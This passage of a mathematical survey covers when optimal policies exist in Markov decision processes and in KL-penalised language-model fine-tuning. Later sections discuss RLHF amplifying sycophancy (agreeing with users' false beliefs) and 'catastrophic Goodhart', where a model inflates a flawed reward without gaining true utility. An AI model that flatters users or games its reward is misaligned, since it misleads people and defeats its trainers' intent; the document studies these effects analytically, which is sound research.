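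In the last row, "almost every" means the exceptional states have probability zero under p. Shreve and Bertsekas (1978), in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control*, credit results of this kind to Blackwell and Strauch, and call such policies p-ε-optimal. The exceptional states can change with p, so there may be no single policy that works for every starting distribution. Shreve and Bertsekas contrast this with problems that meet semicontinuity conditions, where optimal Borel policies exist.

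The guarantee in the last row also depends on discounting. Peerzada (2024), in a critique of Blackwell's later article *Positive Dynamic Programming*, reports an example from that article in which no stationary policy is near-optimal in this sense.

### A larger class of policies

Bertsekas and Shreve obtain policies that work from every state by allowing universally measurable policies as well as Borel ones. A set is universally measurable if, for every probability distribution, it differs from some Borel set only by a set of probability zero. Every distribution therefore assigns it a probability, and expected returns are well defined for universally measurable policies. The projection D is universally measurable but not Borel, and a universally measurable policy can take a best action in every state of that example.

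They prove the general result for cost-minimisation problems with a fixed number of steps. If some action attains the minimum in every state at every step, there is a universally measurable policy that is optimal from every state. If the minimum is not always attained, there is still an ε-optimal one for every ε > 0. Allowing universally measurable policies as well as Borel ones does not change the optimal value, because for any single starting state, each universally measurable policy has a Borel policy with the same expected cost. The larger class is useful because it allows one policy to be optimal from all states.

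A smaller extension would be enough for some purposes. In *The Optimal Reward Operator in Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin find ε-optimal strategies for any fixed number of moves using only sets generated by analytic sets, which are projections of Borel sets. Bertsekas and Shreve use the larger class because composing two functions that are measurable with respect to the smaller class can produce one that is not, which is awkward when each action depends on a state that depends on earlier actions.

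*Universally Measurable Policies in Dynamic Programming* also shows that ε-optimal policies exist in this class, and gives conditions under which the dynamic programming algorithm converges to the optimal cost. *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* (Yu, 2022) shows that ε-optimal policies also exist under several average-cost and risk criteria.

Allowing universally measurable policies solves only the selection problem. If no action attains the supremum, as with the open interval, there is still no optimal policy. The selection problem disappears when the random disturbances can take only countably many values because, as Bertsekas and Shreve note, the integrals become sums and the policy can be any function.

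In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) construct test problems whose optimal policies are known. They cite a measurable selection theorem, in one sentence, to ensure that the policy is admissible. Their quadratic problems hardly need the theorem, because each state has only one best action and an explicit formula gives it.

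### Existence without compact action sets

The actions in those test problems can be any vectors, so the set of actions isn't compact, but best actions still exist because extreme actions have very high costs. In *Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs*, Gupta and Mahajan (2026) prove a general theorem that relies on such costs. They minimise discounted cost and assume that the cost is nonnegative and inf-compact, meaning that for every number ℓ, the state–action pairs with cost at most ℓ form a compact set.

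Their proof uses value iteration but not the contraction property. Take a system with state s, next state s + a, cost s² + a² and γ = 0.9, where s and a can be any real numbers. Starting from v₀ = 0, value iteration gives v₁ = s², v₂ = 1.474s² and v₃ = 1.570s². The sequence never decreases, because costs are nonnegative. It is also bounded above by 2s², the total cost of the policy a = −s, which moves to 0 and stays there at no further cost. The sequence therefore converges, here to about 1.588s², and the optimal action is about −0.588s.

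The general proof follows the same steps. It treats transitions and policies as linear operators, which turn one function into another by averaging. It assumes that at least one policy is stable, so that policy's total discounted cost is finite and value iteration stays bounded. It also fixes a class of policies, such as linear policies, and matching classes of value functions, such as quadratic functions, and assumes that the operators map these classes of functions into each other.

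The class of value functions must also contain the limits of its bounded increasing sequences. This assumption is needed because some classes, such as the Lipschitz functions, whose slopes are bounded, do not contain all such limits. On the interval from 0 to 1, each function −s^k is Lipschitz and the sequence increases with k, but its limit is 0 for s < 1 and −1 at s = 1, which is not continuous and therefore not Lipschitz.

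| | Feinberg and colleagues | Gupta and Mahajan |
|---|---|---|
| Action sets | Compact | May be unbounded, if the cost is inf-compact |
| Rewards | May be unbounded above and below, within conditions (2) and (3) | Bounded above, since costs are bounded below |
| Transitions | Weakly or setwise continuous | Continuous in a metric that matches the class of value functions |
| Choice of best actions | Proved to be possible | Assumed to be possible within the class |
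| Policies compared | All, including those that use the history | Stationary policies in the chosen class |

Example 4 with q_n = 1/n is outside the newer theorem from the start, because its rewards have no upper bound.

The assumption about best actions most needs checking in each application. It requires that, for every inf-compact function of state and action in the relevant class, some policy in the chosen class takes a minimising action in every state. Linear policies satisfy this for quadratic costs. Softmax policies generally don't, as in the earlier example with two actions. Where the assumption holds, the theorem gives an optimal policy in the chosen class, which Feinberg and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee.

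Inf-compactness is also restrictive because it applies to states and actions together. If the cost in the example were a² alone, doing nothing would have zero cost in every state, so it would be optimal. But the theorem would not apply, because the set of state-action pairs with zero cost would include every real number as a state and so would not be compact.

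## Average and total reward without discounting

Two common criteria give all steps equal weight. The total reward of a policy is the limit, as T grows, of the expected sum of its first T rewards, and the average reward is the limit of that sum divided by T. Total reward suits problems that end. The engine problem runs forever, and both always keeping the engine and replacing it when worn earn infinite total reward, so total reward can't rank the two policies. Average reward can rank them, because always keeping the engine earns 0.2 per period in the long run, while replacing it when worn keeps it good two-thirds of the time and earns 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5.

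The running average of the rewards doesn't always have a limit. Suppose an agent can earn 0 or 1 at every step, and chooses 0 once, then 1 twice, then 0 four times, then 1 eight times, and so on. The running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Theorists therefore use either the lower limit or the upper limit of the running average, here 1/3 and 2/3. If rewards are unbounded, the lower limit can be −∞ while the upper limit is +∞. *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) gives an example of this with no choices, in which the reward at step n is (−1)^n 2^n.

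### A stopping problem with no optimal policy

In the earlier wine example, an agent earns 1 − 1/n by stopping at step n and 0 by never stopping. This shows how the proof for discounted problems fails without discounting.

Any policy, random or not, stops at step n with some probability p_n and never stops with the remaining probability. Its expected total reward is Σ p_n(1 − 1/n). This sum is always less than 1, because the probabilities p_n add up to at most 1 and each is multiplied by a number below 1. Randomising therefore can't reach the supremum of 1 either.

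The Bellman equation for this problem is V(n) = max{1 − 1/n, V(n + 1)}. The optimal value function, which is 1 at every step, satisfies it, but so does every constant greater than 1. The Bellman operator is therefore not a contraction, since a contraction has only one fixed point. When V is 1 everywhere, only waiting attains the maximum at each step, so the greedy policy waits forever and earns 0. In the discounted proof, a greedy policy's expected reward over the first n steps was U(s₀) − γ^n E[U(s_n)], and the last term went to zero. Here γ = 1 and the last term stays at 1, so the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 for every n.

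A further difficulty with average reward is that a one-step equation for it has no reward term. A single reward doesn't affect a long-run average, so the average from today equals the average from tomorrow. In a problem with one state, the equation would be g = g.

Discounting restores an optimal policy to the stopping problem. If the payoff at step n is worth γ^n(1 − 1/n), then waiting from step n to step n + 1 multiplies this value by γn²/(n² − 1), for n ≥ 2. That factor is above 1 exactly when n² < 1/(1 − γ), so the agent should stop at the first n whose square is at least 1/(1 − γ):

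| γ | Best step to stop | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 10 (tied with 11) | 0.81 |
| 0.9999 | 100 (tied with 101) | 0.98 |

As γ approaches 1, the value approaches the undiscounted supremum of 1, but the best stopping time goes to infinity. The policies converge to never stopping, which is worth 0. Solving the problem for discount factors ever closer to 1 therefore doesn't lead to an optimal policy for the undiscounted problem. Even at a fixed discount factor, there is no optimal policy if the payoffs grow as fast as discounting shrinks them, as with the improving wine.

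### Finite problems

The stopping problem needs infinitely many states to keep track of n. With finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, a property called Blackwell optimality.

The proof compares the values of policies as functions of γ. The values of a deterministic stationary policy solve a system of linear equations, one for each state, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two different ratios of this kind are equal at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many policies and states, the ranking of the policies in each state stays the same for all γ between some threshold below 1 and 1 itself. A policy that is optimal at one discount factor in this range is optimal at all of them.

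In the engine example, the ranking changes for the last time at γ = 14/23 (about 0.61). Below that, keeping a worn engine is optimal, because the cost of replacing it comes now and the benefit comes later. Above it, replacing worn engines is optimal, so this policy is Blackwell-optimal.

A Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward, defined as the lower limit of the running average. For a stationary policy, (1 − γ) times the discounted return approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1. For any policy with bounded rewards, the lower limit of the running average is at most the lower limit of (1 − γ) times the discounted return as γ approaches 1. No policy has a higher discounted return than the Blackwell-optimal one when γ is close to 1, so none has a higher average reward. The Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises total reward if every policy's expected rewards have a convergent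 sum, because the discounted return then approaches that sum (Abel's theorem).

An average-optimal policy may not be Blackwell-optimal, because a finite delay in reaching higher rewards doesn't lower the long-run average. In the earlier two-state example, an agent earns 1 per step in A or moves to B, where it earns 2 per step. Staying in A for a million steps before moving still gives an average of 2, so this policy is average-optimal. It isn't Blackwell-optimal, since moving immediately is better for every γ above 0.5.

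*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines a Blackwell discount factor, above which any policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell-optimal, and gives a general upper bound on this factor. Solving the discounted problem with γ above that bound therefore yields an average-optimal policy.

### Infinitely many states

*On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) discusses an example from Puterman's textbook in which no deterministic stationary policy is optimal. The states are 1, 2, 3, … and the agent starts in state 1. In state i it can stay, for a reward of 1 − 1/i, or move to state i + 1, for a reward of 0. A deterministic stationary policy either stays forever in the first state i where it chooses to stay, which gives an average reward of 1 − 1/i, or always moves,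 which gives 0. The supremum of these averages is 1, and no deterministic stationary policy attains it.

A policy that uses the history attains an average reward of 1. The agent stays i times in state i and then moves on, so its rewards are 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0 and so on. Compared with earning 1 at every step, it loses 1/i on each of the i stays in state i and 1 on the move, a total of 2 per state. By the time it leaves state k, it has lost 2k over k(k + 3)/2 steps, so its average is (k − 1)/(k + 3). This is 0.69 for k = 10 and 0.96 for k = 100, and it converges to 1.

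In this example, the agent can randomise instead of using memory. If it moves on from state i with probability 1/(i + 1), it stays i times on average, and its long-run average reward is again 1. The example therefore shows only that no deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Mayr and Munday cite a stronger counterexample by Ross, in which even randomised stationary policies can't come arbitrarily close to the supremum.

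Mayr and Munday also work out how much memory an agent may need to maximise the probability that the lower limit of its average reward is at least 0. In countable MDPs, it can need to know both how many steps it has taken and how much reward it has collected. These two numbers are enough for an optimal policy whenever one exists, but neither is enough alone, even with any finite amount of extra memory.

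Sometimes no policy of any kind is optimal. Xia and colleagues mention this possibility and refer to textbooks for examples. A small change to Puterman's problem produces one. Suppose that once the agent stays in state i, it must stay there forever, earning 1 − 1/i at every step. Any policy, even one that randomises or uses the history, then settles in each state i with some probability p_i and otherwise keeps moving forever, for an average reward of 0. Its expected average reward is Σ p_i(1 − 1/i), the same sum as in the stopping problem, so it is always less than 1. The supremum is still 1, because the agent can settle in a state as far along as it likes. Using the upper limit of the running average instead of the lower one gives the same result, because the running average converges on every path. The problem has bounded rewards, at most two actions in each state and deterministic transitions.

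### When average reward is continuous in the policy

Xia and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists among the deterministic stationary policies if these form a compact set and the average cost or reward is continuous in the policy. They apply the earlier argument for compact sets of actions to the set of policies.

Two policies count as close if they take the same actions in states 0 to k for a large k. If each state has finitely many actions, the set of policies is compact under this measure of distance, so an optimal policy exists if the objective is a continuous function of the policy.

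Their own variation on Puterman's problem shows that continuity rules out a jump in the average. Staying in state i costs 1/i and moving costs nothing, so always moving is optimal, with an average cost of 0. The average cost is continuous, and any policy that agrees with always moving in the first k states has an average cost of less than 1/k. Subtracting the costs from 1 turns them into rewards of 1 − 1/i for staying and 1 for moving, so the only difference from Puterman's version is that moving earns 1 instead of 0. In Puterman's version, a policy that first stays somewhere after state k earns an average of more than 1 − 1/k. As k grows, such policies agree with always moving in more and more states and their averages approach 1, but always moving itself earns an average of 0.

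The theorem compares only deterministic stationary policies, so showing that a policy is optimal among all policies generally requires a separate argument. In the version with costs, always moving is optimal among all policies because no cost is negative.

Xia and colleagues apply the theorem to a queue served by several groups of servers, which differ in speed μ and running cost c. Earlier work had shown that any optimal policy must switch on the servers with the lowest c/μ first, but had not proved that an optimal policy exists. To prove this, they assume that the queue is stable under every policy and that the sums defining its long-run behaviour converge uniformly over policies. A policy's actions when the queue is very long then have little effect on the average cost, so the average cost is continuous and an optimal stationary policy exists.

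### Replacing contraction with a weaker condition

Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026), in *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, study how value functions relate to optimal policies when there is no contraction. They minimise cost and give each policy σ an operator T_σ, which takes a guess at future costs and returns the cost of following σ for one step and then incurring the guessed cost. If T_σ has exactly one fixed point, that point is the policy's lifetime cost v_σ. The value function v* is the greatest lower bound of these lifetime costs. They point out that v* can exist without being the lifetime cost of any policy.

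They consider three properties together: an optimal policy exists, v* is the only solution of the Bellman equation, and the optimal policies are exactly the greedy ones for v*. If the one-step operator T_σ of every policy σ has a unique fixed point, all three hold if and only if v* exists and is the only solution of the Bellman equation among functions that have a greedy policy. The stopping problem doesn't meet the fixed-point condition, because the operator for the policy of never stopping replaces V(n) with V(n + 1), so every constant function is a fixed point.

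To guarantee the three properties, they assume that every function in the chosen class has a greedy policy and that each T_σ is globally stable, which means that applying it repeatedly to any starting guess converges to the same fixed point. They don't require a particular rate of convergence. If the Bellman operator T also has a fixed point v, then a policy that is greedy for v has lifetime cost v. For any other policy τ, v = Tv ≤ T_τ v. Applying T_τ repeatedly preserves the inequality, and the right-hand side converges to v_τ, so v ≤ v_τ. This proof uses global stability where the discounted proof used the fact that γ^n E[U(s_n)] vanishes.

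A second version of the theorem replaces the assumption that T has a fixed point with two conditions that are easier to check. The first is that some function b satisfies b ≤ T_σ b for every policy σ, which gives a lower bound on costs. The second is that every decreasing sequence of functions that is bounded below has a greatest lower bound in the class.

Peng and colleagues apply this to undiscounted stopping problems in which both waiting and stopping have bounded, nonnegative costs. They consider the policy that stops as soon as the cost of stopping is no more than the cost of waiting one more step. If this policy always stops eventually, and its expected waiting costs have a bound that holds for all starting states, an optimal policy exists.

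The original stopping problem doesn't meet this condition. If stopping at step n costs the shortfall 1/n and waiting costs 0, stopping always costs more than another step of waiting, so the policy never stops. If waiting instead costs 0.01 per step, the policy stops by step 100, with a total waiting cost of at most 0.99. The theorem then applies, and an agent that starts at step 1 does best to stop at step 10, for a total cost of 0.1 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.19.

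The theorem also covers problems in which no contraction argument works. In one of their examples, a counter falls by 1 at each step until it reaches 0. Waiting when the counter is at k costs 2^(−k). Stopping costs 1, except at 0, where it costs nothing. Waiting until the counter reaches 0 costs less than 1 in total, but the wait can be arbitrarily long. If two starting guesses differ by a small ε everywhere, then after n rounds of value iteration they still differ by ε at every k above n. The largest gap therefore never shrinks, even though the gap at any given k eventually disappears.

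They treat Abraham Wald's problem of sequential testing as a special case of undiscounted stopping. In this problem, a statistician pays for each observation until ready to decide which of two probability densities produced the data. They prove that an optimal rule exists whenever the two densities differ on a set of positive measure. Their theorems still assume that greedy policies exist. This assumption can fail when there are infinitely many actions, so they list relaxing it as an open problem.

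### Transitions chosen by an adversary

In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some uncertainty set, and the agent maximises its return under the worst probabilities in that set. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) studies robust MDPs with finitely many states and actions and a compact uncertainty set. An adversary who knows the agent's policy chooses the transition probabilities once.

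The results depend on whether the adversary can choose the transitions for each action separately (sa-rectangular sets) or has to make one choice that affects all the actions in a state (s-rectangular sets, which they also take to be convex):

| Criterion | Separate choice for each action | One choice for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted | A deterministic stationary policy is optimal | A stationary policy is optimal, but it may have to randomise |
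| Average | A deterministic stationary policy is optimal | An optimal policy may not exist, or may have to change with time |
| Blackwell | An optimal policy may not exist | An optimal policy may not exist |

One example with no average-optimal policy has three states and two actions, go and wait. An adversary picks a number p from 0 to 1. If the agent goes, it earns 1 forever with probability p and 0 forever otherwise. If it waits, it earns 1 forever with probability 1 − p, and otherwise stays where it is and earns 0 for that step. An agent that goes with a small probability ε at each step has an expected average reward of at least 1 − ε whatever p is, so the supremum is 1. To attain it, a policy would have to average 1 for every p, and no policy does. If the agent never goes, p = 1 leaves it waiting forever with an average of 0. If it ever goes with positive probability, any p strictly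 between 0 and 1 gives it some chance of earning 0 forever.

A second example, based on a game known as the Big Match, has an optimal policy, but not a stationary one. Stopping gives an expected average reward of 1 − p and continuing forever gives p, where the adversary chooses p. A stationary policy that never stops earns 0 if the adversary picks p = 0. A stationary policy with a positive probability of stopping eventually stops, so it earns 0 if the adversary picks p = 1. A policy that tosses a fair coin at the first step to decide between stopping immediately and continuing forever earns (1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2 whatever p is, and no policy can guarantee more.

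When the adversary chooses separately for each action, an average-optimal policy exists even though the adversary may have no best choice. Suppose the adversary can make the agent leave its starting state with any probability α per step. When the agent leaves, the adversary can send it to a reward of −1 forever with probability up to 1 − α, and otherwise the agent earns 0 forever. For α > 0, the average reward can be as low as −(1 − α), which approaches −1 as α goes to 0. But if α = 0, the agent never leaves and earns 0. The infimum of −1 is therefore not attained, even though the adversary's set of choices is compact. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that no policy has a better worst-case average than the best deterministic stationary policy. There are finitely many of these policies, so the agent has an optimal one.

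*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes (2023)* had already shown that, in robust problems, policies that are optimal for discount factors close enough to 1 are also optimal for average reward. According to Grand-Clément and colleagues, that work assumed that every policy and every choice of transitions produces a chain with a single recurrent class, or group of states in which the process ends up. They prove the result without this assumption, for uncertainty sets that allow a separate choice of transitions for each action.

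Blackwell optimality can still fail for such sets. Grand-Clément and colleagues construct a problem in which the worst-case values of two actions, as functions of γ, cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1. The better action keeps changing, so no policy is optimal for all discount factors near 1. This can't happen in an ordinary finite MDP, where the values are ratios of polynomials in γ. The failure is mild, however, because some deterministic stationary policy has a return whose gap from the best possible, multiplied by 1 − γ, tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. The deterministic stationary policies with this property are exactly the average-optimal ones.

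These endless crossings can't occur if the uncertainty set is definable. Grand-Clément and colleagues call a set definable if it can be built from polynomials and exponentials by a procedure that may also eliminate variables. A definable function of one variable can't switch between rising and falling infinitely often, so a Blackwell-optimal policy exists. Sets that contain every distribution within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence or Wasserstein distance of an estimate are definable, as are nearly all the sets researchers use in practice.

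Definability doesn't guarantee that one policy is optimal for all discount factors near 1 if the adversary makes one choice for all the actions in a state. In a one-decision example with γ ≥ 1/2, the only optimal policy takes one of the actions with probability 1 − 1/(2γ), which is 0.444 at γ = 0.9 and 0.495 at γ = 0.99. This probability changes with γ, so no policy is optimal for two discount factors in that range.

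## The KL-penalised objective and when its closed-form optimum exists

For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, whether an optimal policy exists depends on how the reward behaves across a possibly infinite set of responses. Fix a prompt, leave it out of the notation, and take the reward r(y) as given. The objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Most papers on the subject give its maximiser as a formula:

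π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) under the reference policy.

The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It can only do so if it is finite.

### Proof of the formula

Suppose that Z is finite. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective makes the terms in π_ref cancel, so for any policy π with a finite divergence from the reference policy,

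J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. The objective therefore cannot exceed β log Z, and only π* can attain this value.

In the remaining borderline case, Z is finite but π* has an infinite expected reward. Suppose response n has reward n and a reference probability proportional to e^(−n)/n², with β = 1. Then π* gives response n a probability proportional to 1/n², and its expected reward is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which diverges. The penalty is also infinite, so J(π*) is ∞ − ∞. The supremum over policies with finite divergence is still β log Z, but none of them attains it. For a given reward, this can happen at only one value of β, because π* has a finite expected reward at any larger β and Z is infinite at any smaller β.

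If Z is infinite, the formula gives every response a probability of zero, and the objective has no upper bound, even if the penalty β is large. To show this, we can use a policy that excludes all responses with a reward above some number N and gives the others probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). By the same calculation, the value of this policy is exactly β log Z_N, where Z_N is its normalising constant. As N grows, Z_N goes to infinity, and so does the policy's value.

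### Where the condition appears in the literature

Z is finite if there are finitely many responses, because it is then a finite sum. It is also finite if the reward has an upper bound B, because Z is then at most exp(B/β).

In the appendix to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explicitly assume that Z is finite and prove the identity above for any set of responses, with a β that is the reciprocal of the one here. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model.) Their main text gives the formula without this assumption, although its results depend on it. One of these results concerns sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. If the reference policy agrees with probability p, the optimum agrees with probability p + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages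 of exp(r/β) over agreeing and disagreeing responses. If Z is infinite, there is no optimum to compare with the reference policy. Shapira and colleagues also note that when the penalty is weak, a few rare responses with very high rewards can dominate these averages, even if agreeing responses have the lower reward on average.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, assumes that rewards are bounded above so that exp(r/β) has a finite average. Fan then sets the derivative of the objective to zero and uses strict concavity to show that the solution is the only maximum. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, work with bounded rewards and define probability distributions over finite sets, so this average is always finite. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, write Z as a sum over all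 responses and attach no condition to it in their main text. The omission is harmless if responses have a maximum length, but they don't state such a limit where they introduce the formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from a rearrangement of the same formula.

### A reward for passing a test

A simple bounded reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. If the reference policy answers correctly with probability 0.1 and β = 0.5, then Z = 0.9 + 0.1 × e² ≈ 1.64. The optimal policy answers correctly with probability 0.1 × e²/1.64, or about 45%.

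By the identity, this policy has an objective value of 0.5 × log 1.64 = 0.247, compared with 0.1 for the reference policy. A policy that always answers correctly earns a reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference policy is log 10 = 2.30, so its value is 1 − 0.5 × 2.30 = −0.15, which is lower than the reference policy's. With a weaker penalty, the optimal policy answers correctly more often, reaching 99.96% at β = 0.1. It does not reach 100% for any β > 0, because the formula gives positive probability to every response that the reference policy can produce.

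The optimal policy also can't produce responses that the reference policy never produces. If the reference policy has no chance of answering correctly, Z = 1 and the optimal policy is the reference policy.

### A reward for every token

An optimum can disappear even when each token (the unit of text that a language model produces at each step) earns only a small reward. Suppose that after each token the reference policy continues with probability q and stops otherwise, and that a response earns c per token. A response of length n has probability (1 − q)q^(n−1) and reward cn. In the sum for Z, each extra token multiplies the term by q·exp(c/β), so Z is finite only if

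q·exp(c/β) < 1.

When this holds, the optimal policy has the same form as the reference policy, but with a continuation probability of q·exp(c/β) instead of q. For example, if q = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the average length before training is 100 tokens and the average reward is 1. The condition requires β to exceed 0.01/log(1/0.99), or about 0.995.

| β | Average length under the optimal policy |
|---|---|
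| 5 | 125 |
| 2 | 198.5 |
| 1.1 | 1,043 |
| 1 | about 19,900 |
| 0.995 or less (approximately) | No optimal policy |

This is not apparent from the formula for the objective. Lowering β from 2 to 1.1 produces longer responses, but at 0.9 the problem has no solution.

A maximum length restores an optimum, because there are then finitely many lengths. Suppose the cap forbids longer responses without changing the relative probabilities of the others. At β = 0.5, the optimal probability of each length is then about 1% higher than that of the length before it, up to the cap, so about 63% of the probability lies on the last 100 permitted lengths. A cap of 1,000 tokens gives an average length of about 900, and a cap of 10,000 gives about 9,900. If the cap instead truncates longer responses, half of the probability falls on responses of exactly the maximum length. An optimal policy exists in all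 of these cases, but it depends mostly on the cap, which was chosen to limit memory use or cost.

### An entropy bonus with no reference policy

Some methods drop the reference policy and use an entropy bonus instead. They maximise E_π[r] + αH(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y) is the entropy of the policy and α > 0 is the strength of the bonus. The corresponding formula makes π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)/α). Its partition function is the sum of exp(r(y)/α) over all responses, with no reference probabilities to shrink the terms.

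If there are infinitely many responses, this sum is infinite for every bounded reward, because every term is at least some fixed positive number. Bounding the reward therefore does not guarantee an optimum here, although it does under the KL penalty.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1. A policy that generates two tokens uniformly at random has an entropy of 2 × log 50,000 = 21.6, which adds 2.16 to the objective, more than the highest possible reward. Each further random token adds another 1.08, so no policy is optimal. With a maximum length, an optimal policy exists, but it puts at least 69% of its probability on strings of exactly that length, whatever the reward is.

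Zhang and colleagues describe entropy regularisation as KL regularisation with a uniform reference policy. This is correct for a finite set of responses, but an infinite set of responses has no uniform distribution.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, state the closed form for the entropy bonus without a condition on its partition function in their main text. They note that a model can trivially raise its entropy by writing longer responses, so in training they divide each response's contribution to the entropy by its length. This keeps the bonus bounded but changes the objective, so the closed form no longer applies. The supremum may also be finite without any policy attaining it.

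They trained three Pythia language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise text. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well for KL-penalised training, all three models over-optimised, meaning they increased the learned reward at the expense of summary quality. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. The smallest model trained stably at 10⁻⁷, but it did about as well without an entropy bonus. These results don't test the argument above, because each setting had only one run and the length-normalised bonus isn't the one that leaves the objective without an optimum. They do suggest that an entropy bonus is a poor substitute for a reference policy.

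### Heavy-tailed rewards

In the token example, a strong enough penalty keeps Z finite because the reward's upper tail falls exponentially, but no penalty is strong enough if the tail is heavy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a reward heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, exp(tx) times the probability of a reward above x goes to infinity as x grows. Setting t = 1/β shows that Z is then infinite for every β.

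| Upper tail of the reward under the reference policy | When Z is finite |
|---|---|
| Bounded above | For every β > 0 |
| Lighter than every exponential, such as a normal distribution | For every β > 0 |
| Exponential, falling as exp(−λx) | Only for β > 1/λ |
| Heavy, such as a power law | Never |

"Catastrophic Goodhart" examines how this affects a model trained on a flawed reward. It writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

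By Theorem 1 of the paper, if a reward distribution is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. The construction gives rewards above a threshold t a total probability of c/t and scales down the probability of the rest. Since the rewards above t have total probability c/t, they raise the mean by at least about c. For a heavy tail, the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows.

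The table applies this with c = 10 to two tails, one where the probability of exceeding t is t^(−3) and one where it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Probability given to rewards above t | KL divergence, power-law tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

In every row the mean rises from 1.5 to about 16 under the power law, and from 1 to about 11 under the exponential. Under the power law, this increase requires almost no KL divergence when t is large, because extreme rewards were not that rare to begin with. Under the exponential, the KL divergence approaches 10 as t grows.

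By Theorem 2, if a quantity has a light tail, bounding the divergence also bounds its mean, and the mean approaches its value under the reference policy as the divergence goes to zero. The identity for J gives a short proof. Since J(π) is at most β log Z, the mean of r under any policy is at most β log Z + β KL(π‖π_ref), for any β that makes Z finite. As β grows, β log Z approaches the mean of r under the reference policy, so a small divergence allows only a small increase in the mean.

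Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A language model appends tokens one at a time, each string arises from only one sequence of tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished string. Token probabilities can therefore produce any distribution over strings. Kwa and colleagues build a policy by multiplying each string's probability under the reference policy by a factor that depends only on the string's reward, so the divergence between the policies is no larger than the divergence between their reward distributions. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy.

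Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed. By Theorem 2, as the divergence of these policies goes to zero, their expected utility approaches that of the untrained model, while their expected reward goes to infinity. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They note that these policies are only one family of high-scoring policies and not the optimum, which doesn't exist. They think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence without limit, in which case the true utility might also rise. The objective doesn't determine which happens, so the outcome depends on the training algorithm.

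Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the divergence doesn't restore an optimum, because the policies in Theorem 3 eventually satisfy any positive limit.

### An optimum that Theorem 4 takes for granted

Under Theorem 4, the paper's positive result, the expected utility of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β falls to 0 if X and V both have light tails, V is unbounded and U has a continuous distribution. According to the discussion, X and V must also be independent. The proof gives the probabilities of the optimal policy for a fixed β without showing that the policy exists.

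The optimal policy may not exist when β is small. An exponential tail counts as light by the paper's definition, but it makes Z infinite once β is small enough. For example, suppose that X and V are independent and exponentially distributed, with rates 1 and 2 respectively. They satisfy all the assumptions of the theorem, but Z is infinite whenever β ≤ 1. No optimal policy exists for those values of β, so the limit of its utility as β falls to 0 is undefined.

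The natural repair would be to let β fall to 1 instead. This doesn't rescue the conclusion:

| β | Expected error | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.92 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 0.99 |
| 1 or less | No optimal policy | No optimal policy |

The expected error grows without limit, but the expected utility never exceeds 1. Nearly all of the optimisation goes towards increasing whichever of the two has the heavier exponential tail. If both had rate 1, the expected utility would also grow without limit.

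If both tails are lighter than every exponential, Z is finite for every β and the theorem is correct. Because X and V are independent, the optimal policy reweights the utility by exp(V/β) regardless of the error, so the expected utility rises towards the top of its range as β falls. For a standard normal V, the expected utility is 1/β.

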